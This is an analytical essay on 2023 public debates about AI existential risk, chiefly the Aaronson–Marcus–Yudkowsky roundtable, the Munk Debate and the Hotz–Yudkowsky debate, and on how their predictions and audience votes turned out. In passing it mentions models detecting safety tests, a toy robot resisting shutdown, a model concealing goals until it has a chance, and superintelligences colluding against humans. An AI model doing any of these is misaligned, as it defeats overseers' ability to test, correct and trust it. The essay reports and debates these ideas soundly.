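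Aaronson said he agreed "200%" that Marcus had behaved badly towards someone presenting relevant data, though he thought Twitter might be partly to blame. He was objecting to Marcus's conduct, which doesn't settle whether Marcus was right. Three successes don't show that GPT-4 can reason reliably, but the paper's author overreached in concluding that it was utterly incapable of reasoning. As Yudkowsky commented at the time, failures show only that a system cannot reason *reliably*.

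Marcus had been more careful on the programme. When Aaronson listed things GPT could do without having been designed to, such as writing code and poetry, Marcus said only that it did none of them "all that reliably well." Nick Drozd, the first commenter on the blog, thought both men were right and was perplexed that a system might keep getting more powerful while remaining randomly stupid. Aaronson replied that the technology wasn't static, and that someone could have looked at the Wright brothers' plane and dismissed all talk of carrying passengers across the Atlantic.

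### Who else used the transcript

The four automatic notices under Aaronson's post give some idea of how the transcript spread. Three linked to copies of the same magazine essay, and the fourth to a copy of an economics post titled "AI control and monetary policy."

The same opening appears on Econlib, an economics site, where the writer picked out Marcus's remark that GPT-4 had become hard to study. Marcus suspected that whenever critics published an example of the model failing, the example ended up in its training data, so a later success might show only that the model had seen the answer. This presumably appeals to an economist because central banks have a similar problem, since an indicator can become less informative once people start acting on it.

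*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, by Tam Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), appeared in Nautilus five days after the episode's public release. They mentioned Aaronson only for his work on watermarking, which they found encouraging, though they thought such efforts "far too little, and perhaps too late." They argued that controlling a superintelligence would require people to explain its choices, predict them and check those predictions, and that nobody can do this for a mind far beyond their own. In this respect they were more pessimistic than Yudkowsky, who thought the problem was solvable given enough time and unlimited retries.

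The economics writer was making a point about measurement, and Hunt and Yampolskiy wanted an example of a scientist turning his attention to safety, so neither piece is a verdict on the debate.

### How the predictions turned out

The guests made few checkable predictions. Their clearest disagreement was about whether language models would stop making things up. Yudkowsky said it "wouldn't surprise me very much" if some had stopped by 2025, while Marcus said it would surprise him.

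Models were still making things up in 2025, so Marcus comes out slightly ahead. Yudkowsky never said they were likely to have stopped by then. Suppose he gave that a 30% chance and Marcus gave it 10%. (These numbers are illustrative, as neither man offered any.) Then Yudkowsky thought the actual outcome 70% likely and Marcus thought it 90% likely, a ratio of only 9 to 7 in Marcus's favour.

Marcus took invented facts as evidence that developers couldn't get a model to follow even a basic principle like honesty. He joked that GPT was "frequently wrong, never in doubt," and said that he might forget a reference but wouldn't invent one complete with page numbers. Aaronson admitted that he might well invent one himself if he wasn't allowed to use Google. He also saw improvement. GPT-3 produced a bogus proof when asked to prove that there are only finitely many primes, while GPT-4 identified the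 request as a trick question.

Yudkowsky argued that developers might well fix hallucination and that a superintelligence would kill everyone anyway, because the two problems were different. He was too relaxed about hallucination, but his argument about extinction didn't depend on whether developers fixed it.

Marcus also predicted that GPT-5 would be nothing like artificial general intelligence and wouldn't differ qualitatively from GPT-4 in the ways relevant to Yudkowsky's worries. Yudkowsky guessed that GPT-5 wouldn't end the world, but added that he didn't know. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and, as both expected, it did not end the world.

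The rest of Marcus's prediction is difficult to score because he didn't say what would count as a qualitative difference. If he meant that models would become able to take over the world, he was right that this hadn't happened. But Yudkowsky was also worried about models that can identify which answer testers are looking for, and by 2025 models were detecting tests often enough to make some safety results hard to interpret. It would be hard to argue that this isn't a relevant change. Aaronson did better with a vaguer forecast. He said that AutoGPT, a program that let GPT act on the internet by itself, was so far pretty ineffective at gaining power or copying itself, but that he expected this to change. Agents have since become far more capable of working by themselves, although that isn't the same as seizing power.

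Aaronson also hoped that AI might solve some of the great mysteries of existence, such as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. "Let it be by AI," he said. He had spent the past year trying and failing to get original scientific insights out of GPT-4, and he wasn't sure whether to be disappointed or relieved. He gave no date for any of this, so it was more a hope than a forecast.

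One of the best forecasts came from starspawn0, in the comments, who expected AI systems to become "lopsided", otherworldly at some things and merely very good at others, and thought they might improve much faster than people expected by learning from machine-generated data. Many people doubted that a model could learn anything new this way, but starspawn0 argued that it is often easier to make up a problem together with its solution than to solve the problem from scratch. For example, to teach a model to sort numbers, you can scramble a sorted list, which gives you a question and its answer without sorting anything. To teach a model to find mistakes in a paragraph, you can ask it to plant one first.

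This sort of training produces no new facts about the world, but it can teach the model a new skill. Mathematics is a promising subject for it because a proof is usually easier to check than to find. Later models did turn out lopsided, too. Some reasoned impressively in other areas but still played chess poorly.

### Foresight and the case for extinction

A reader called matt asked why Yudkowsky got credit for starting the field of alignment when science fiction had covered the subject for decades. Matt had read that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once imagined an AI using up all of Earth's resources to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

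Aaronson told matt that Yudkowsky's main contribution was saying that the danger was real and urgent, and then building a social movement around it. Another reader, Prasanna, asked how several months of using GPT-4 had changed Aaronson's view of where AI was heading, but got no answer in the thread.

Of the guests, Aaronson came closest to conceding to another, in a 2025 blog post titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post shares its title with a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, set out their case for doom. Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and that "the least I can do is update," and he told his readers to update too. But he also announced that he would debate Soares that weekend about the orthogonality thesis, which he called one of the crucial underpinnings of their case. He could admire their foresight and still think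 that a premise of their argument needed defending. On the programme, Yudkowsky had seen "no obvious blocking point" to more capable AI, and models have kept improving. Someone can credit him for that and still expect the resulting systems to do what people want.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer, so they criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book instead. They have a stake in the debate, since they published the essay on the website of their own AI company, Mechanize, and began by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. Del had made a similar complaint on Aaronson's blog two years earlier, comparing Yudkowsky to believers who say that God planted the fossils to test our faith.

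The charge is fair to only some of what Yudkowsky said on the programme. People can test whether training for capability gives a model goals that nobody intended. Yudkowsky said that toy models had already shown a robot resisting shutdown when it plans for the long term. Jacob Drori asked in the comments which paper he meant, and nobody replied. Concealment is harder to test, because a model waiting for its chance may act just like a well-behaved one.

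The claim that the first serious failure kills everyone is the hardest to test, because nobody would survive to record a failure that confirmed it. It could still be true, but Yudkowsky can't earn trust in it by being right about how capable AI would become, and Marcus can't refute it by being right about hallucination.

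## The roundtable beside the Munk Debate and the Hotz–Yudkowsky debate

By the summer of 2023, AI risk was a mainstream subject. The pause letter and the Senate hearing with Altman and Marcus had put it in the news, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters polled in July agreed with that statement. Hughes released the roundtable between the Munk Debate, held in a Toronto concert hall in June, and the Hotz–Yudkowsky debate, streamed live in August.

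### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debates are a Toronto series in which the audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains votes wins. On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The hall was sold out (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*), and a later sold-out debate there drew 3,000 people (Munk Debates, *Be it Resolved, this is America's golden age*).

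Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, had "spearheaded" the pause letter with Elon Musk, according to Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Mitchell studies analogy and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

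LeCun and Mitchell were on the same team but didn't agree on much. LeCun thought superintelligence was possible but that people would make it docile, and he considered the risk about as small as that of an asteroid wiping us out. Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time and that talk of extinction distracted from the harm AI was already doing. Bengio said he had believed superhuman AI was a long way off until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind.

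Before the Munk Debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for second votes by email. The video showed support falling to 61%, which the organisers later corrected to 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* put the gain at 4%, probably because of rounding.

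This result alarmed Karl von Wendt, who took the risk seriously and had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. His post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), published on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, asked what had gone wrong. Readers on both sites doubted that anything had. Nobody knew how many people had answered the email, and if 300 had, chance alone could easily have moved the result by five points. One EA Forum reader had been in the hall and couldn't get the voting page to load.

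Another EA Forum commenter pointed out that debates like this tend to favour the minority, because a side that starts with two thirds of the audience has twice as many people to lose. If 9% of each camp switched, the supporters would lose about 6% of the whole audience and gain about 3%. Support would then fall from 67% to 64%, as it did in this debate, even if both teams were equally persuasive.

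The vote is therefore almost no evidence of who argued better. It is weak evidence against the large shift towards the worried side that von Wendt had hoped for. He had also looked at a show of hands among the people sitting behind the stage and found it nearly tied.

Von Wendt thought LeCun did well in the Munk Debate because he looked like the moderate, since Mitchell dismissed the danger completely and Bengio and Tegmark agreed with each other about nearly everything. He suggested that the worried side try the same thing by pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky, though an EA Forum commenter thought Yudkowsky would be a terrible choice for that stage. The roundtable, which the guests recorded about a week after the debate, happened to have roughly this mix, with Marcus and Aaronson taking the risk seriously but disagreeing with Yudkowsky's certainty. This may have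 made Marcus and Aaronson more persuasive, but nobody measured it.

One of von Wendt's LessWrong readers thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and called Tegmark's arguments "obvious strawmans", but still moved towards Bengio's view, because LeCun and Mitchell had only made points the reader already accepted. In the comments, Bengio corrected von Wendt, who had listed him as putting existential risk at 10 to 50%. That range was for superhuman AI, and Bengio had got it by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands.

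A longer analysis on LessWrong focused less on the vote than on how the two teams had talked past each other. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark said people had to admit the risk to solve it. It's possible to agree with both, just as a fire brigade can treat the danger of fire spreading through a city as extremely serious while an outsider says that such fires are rare because there is a fire brigade. The motion had no time limit and did not mention language models, but all four speakers spent time on how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it. They also drifted into which policies would be good and whether other problems deserved more attention.

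The analysis came from someone who favoured the motion, but the complaint is fair to both teams and is another reason not to give the vote much weight. An audience member who agreed with LeCun that badly designed AI would be dangerous could reasonably have voted either way, depending on how they read "poses". The podcast MLST devoted an episode to a different complaint. The episode's hosts, Tim Scarfe and David Foster, found the arguments largely speculative and said that Tegmark had no credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction.

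### Hotz against Yudkowsky

George Hotz, a programmer and entrepreneur, became known for hacking the iPhone and later worked on self-driving cars. He debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes on 15 August 2023, live on Twitter and YouTube. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderated. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) lists about 202,000 views.

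The Hotz–Yudkowsky debate had no motion, and Hotz mostly chose the topics. He started by granting a good deal, including that AI could improve itself and that the orthogonality thesis was true. But he denied that an AI on a server farm could suddenly become clever enough to kill everyone with "diamond nanobots", the microscopic machines in some of Yudkowsky's scenarios. Yudkowsky answered that his argument didn't require a sudden jump, only a large enough gap between what AIs and humans could do. Hotz kept returning to speed because he thought it determined when to shut AI down and whether there would be time to solve alignment.

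In the last half hour or so, Hotz and Yudkowsky disagreed more specifically about whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Yudkowsky thought superintelligences would find a way to cooperate with one another and would leave humans out. Hotz thought they would betray one another and go on fighting.

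The day after the debate, Hotz (2023) wrote in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he was "so glad we reached an empirical point of disagreement" and that he was 99% sure such cooperation was impossible for complex systems with limited time. He knew MIRI had shown it was possible for certain simple programs that can read each other's source code and prove things about how the other will behave. But he couldn't see practical AIs proving such things, and he said the last thing he would do in a negotiation is hand over his source code.

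LessWrong readers argued about this too. One asked for a working system that cooperates, can't be exploited and runs on a realistic computer. Another supplied papers, including one on how to cooperate without infinite computing power, and suggested that each AI could submit a simple, readable program to negotiate for it. The first reader wasn't satisfied, because each side would still need to know that the code it was shown is the code the other side is running. Hotz seems to have the stronger case about what anyone has built so far. His 99% is harder to justify, because it is a claim about what minds far more capable than ours could never work out.

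It's also unclear why Hotz found his conclusion comforting. A world of superintelligences that can't make peace sounds like a bad place to be human, and Patel asked during the debate why any of this would save us. Hotz answered partly that it would take a long time. On his blog he estimated that all the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of computing power and all its humans 160,000, so the machines would need to double sixteen times to catch up. He assumed a doubling every four years, which gives about 64 years. The estimate depends on that doubling time and treats raw computing power as what matters, whereas Yudkowsky had objected on air that people are very bad at combining their brainpower.

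Reviews of the Hotz–Yudkowsky debate were mixed. Mowshowitz, in *AI #25*, thought the first half went well and the second half less well, with "too much breadth and not enough depth". In separate notes on the debate, he wrote that Yudkowsky has standard answers and that a good conversation with him has to get past them, but that Hotz usually moved on to a new topic once he had heard one, even when it wasn't fully convincing. He also wrote that Hotz hadn't prepared for the discussion of cooperation, but praised him for arguing in good faith. Mowshowitz quoted Roon, a popular Twitter commentator on AI, who hadn't heard Hotz "give a single interesting response", and mostly agreed with Roon.

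Other viewers criticised both men. The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* agreed with Hotz that timing matters but objected that he treated not knowing when dangerous AI would arrive as a reason to think it was decades off. It also faulted Yudkowsky for passing too quickly over rapid self-improvement, on which the two men did disagree. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, found the debate fun but frustrating. He wanted the speakers to find one disagreement, hear the case and the rebuttal, and decide whether they had resolved it before moving on. One commenter under Mowshowitz's notes had expected human-level AI in one to three years, but by the end was thinking of something closer to ten.

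### Did the roundtable need a winner?

| | Munk Debate | Roundtable | Hotz–Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 June 2023, live | 28 July 2023, about a month after recording | 15 August 2023, live |
| Form | Two teams and a motion | Open conversation among three guests | Two opponents, no motion |
| Vote | Before and after | None | None |
| Did everyone accept that catastrophe was possible? | No | Yes | Largely, though Hotz rejected a sudden one |
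| Host | Kept speakers to a structure | Asked questions and argued with Yudkowsky himself | Mostly stayed out, with a few pointed questions |
| Main written response | Forum posts about the vote and the arguments | Comments under Aaronson's transcript | Mowshowitz's notes, blog posts and forum comments |

Aaronson guessed that Hughes had wanted the three people who differed most while still accepting that AI could go catastrophically wrong and that discussing this was not merely a "distraction" from nearer harms. These criteria would have ruled out Mitchell. The guests therefore did not have to spend ninety minutes on whether the subject was worth discussing, but they also did not fall into two obvious sides, which may be why the roundtable drew less comment.

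The roundtable drew less comment on LessWrong, where Mowshowitz gave it one line, but not everywhere. Aaronson's readers left 74 comments, while the EA Forum copy of von Wendt's post had 24. Aaronson had also given people a full transcript and a place to argue about it, so some of the discussion that would otherwise have gone to the forums may have happened there.

A vote clearly can generate commentary, since von Wendt would hardly have asked whether Bengio and Tegmark lost without one. But the Hotz debate had no vote either, and people still wrote posts about it. On the EA Forum, the analysis of how the Munk speakers talked past each other also scored higher than von Wendt's post about who lost, 143 to 80. Scores depend partly on who the author is, but these readers don't seem to have cared mainly about who won.

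Having two opponents may matter more than having a winner, because a debate in which one man raises objections and the other answers them is easier to take notes on than a conversation with shifting alliances. The Hotz debate is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with others.

Mowshowitz called the roundtable duplicative, which probably explains why he gave it only one line. But he made much the same complaint about the Hotz debate, saying the two men "cover all the usual bases", and still gave it its own post. He may have done so because Hotz was a new opponent, even if many of his arguments were old. Aaronson had known Yudkowsky's views for years, and Marcus was already a familiar critic of language models.

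A loss of interest in AI risk can't explain much, because the Hotz debate came only eighteen days after the roundtable's public release. Timing could still matter because Hotz and Yudkowsky debated live, so many people watched at once and could react together, while the roundtable was a month old by the time most people could hear it.

Audience size alone might explain the difference, but there is no listening figure for the roundtable to compare with the 202,000 views. The makeup of the audience probably mattered too, since Patel's viewers likely included more people who write about AI on forums than Hughes's did.

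The three events differ in too many ways to isolate one cause of their different receptions. A new opponent on a live stream seems to explain the extra attention to the Hotz debate better than the prospect of a winner does. The Munk vote had a clearer effect on what people wrote about than on how much they wrote.

### Later debates

Both formats remained in use. On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky joined an online panel with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, transhumanists he had known since the mailing lists of the 1990s and early 2000s. Like the roundtable, the panel brought together old acquaintances with no obvious teams, and Yudkowsky was the most pessimistic person present. He again proposed a treaty backed by a willingness to bomb data centres, while others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, and Vita-More told her friends that they were "not aligned".

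Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reviewed it warmly. The reviewer, a self-declared transhumanist, wasn't persuaded by Yudkowsky but loved hearing the same people discuss the same issues as in the late 1990s.

Liron Shapira now hosts a regular show of one-on-one debates called Doom Debates. Introducing himself on another podcast, Shapira says his guests have included both Marcus and Yudkowsky. At the LessOnline conference in Berkeley in June 2026, he argued against one challenger at a time that AI will probably cause human extinction. The audience voted there too, but on when to bring in the next challenger.

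A Harvard event in March 2026 came closer to measuring persuasion. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave a thirteen-minute talk, and then Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, put objections to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched the two sets of answers for 89 people. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose by six points, to 57%.

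Among the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two people running the survey. But the survey tracked individuals, so it could show that 29 people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The Munk totals would be the same whether a few dozen people had changed their minds or several hundred had switched sides in both directions.
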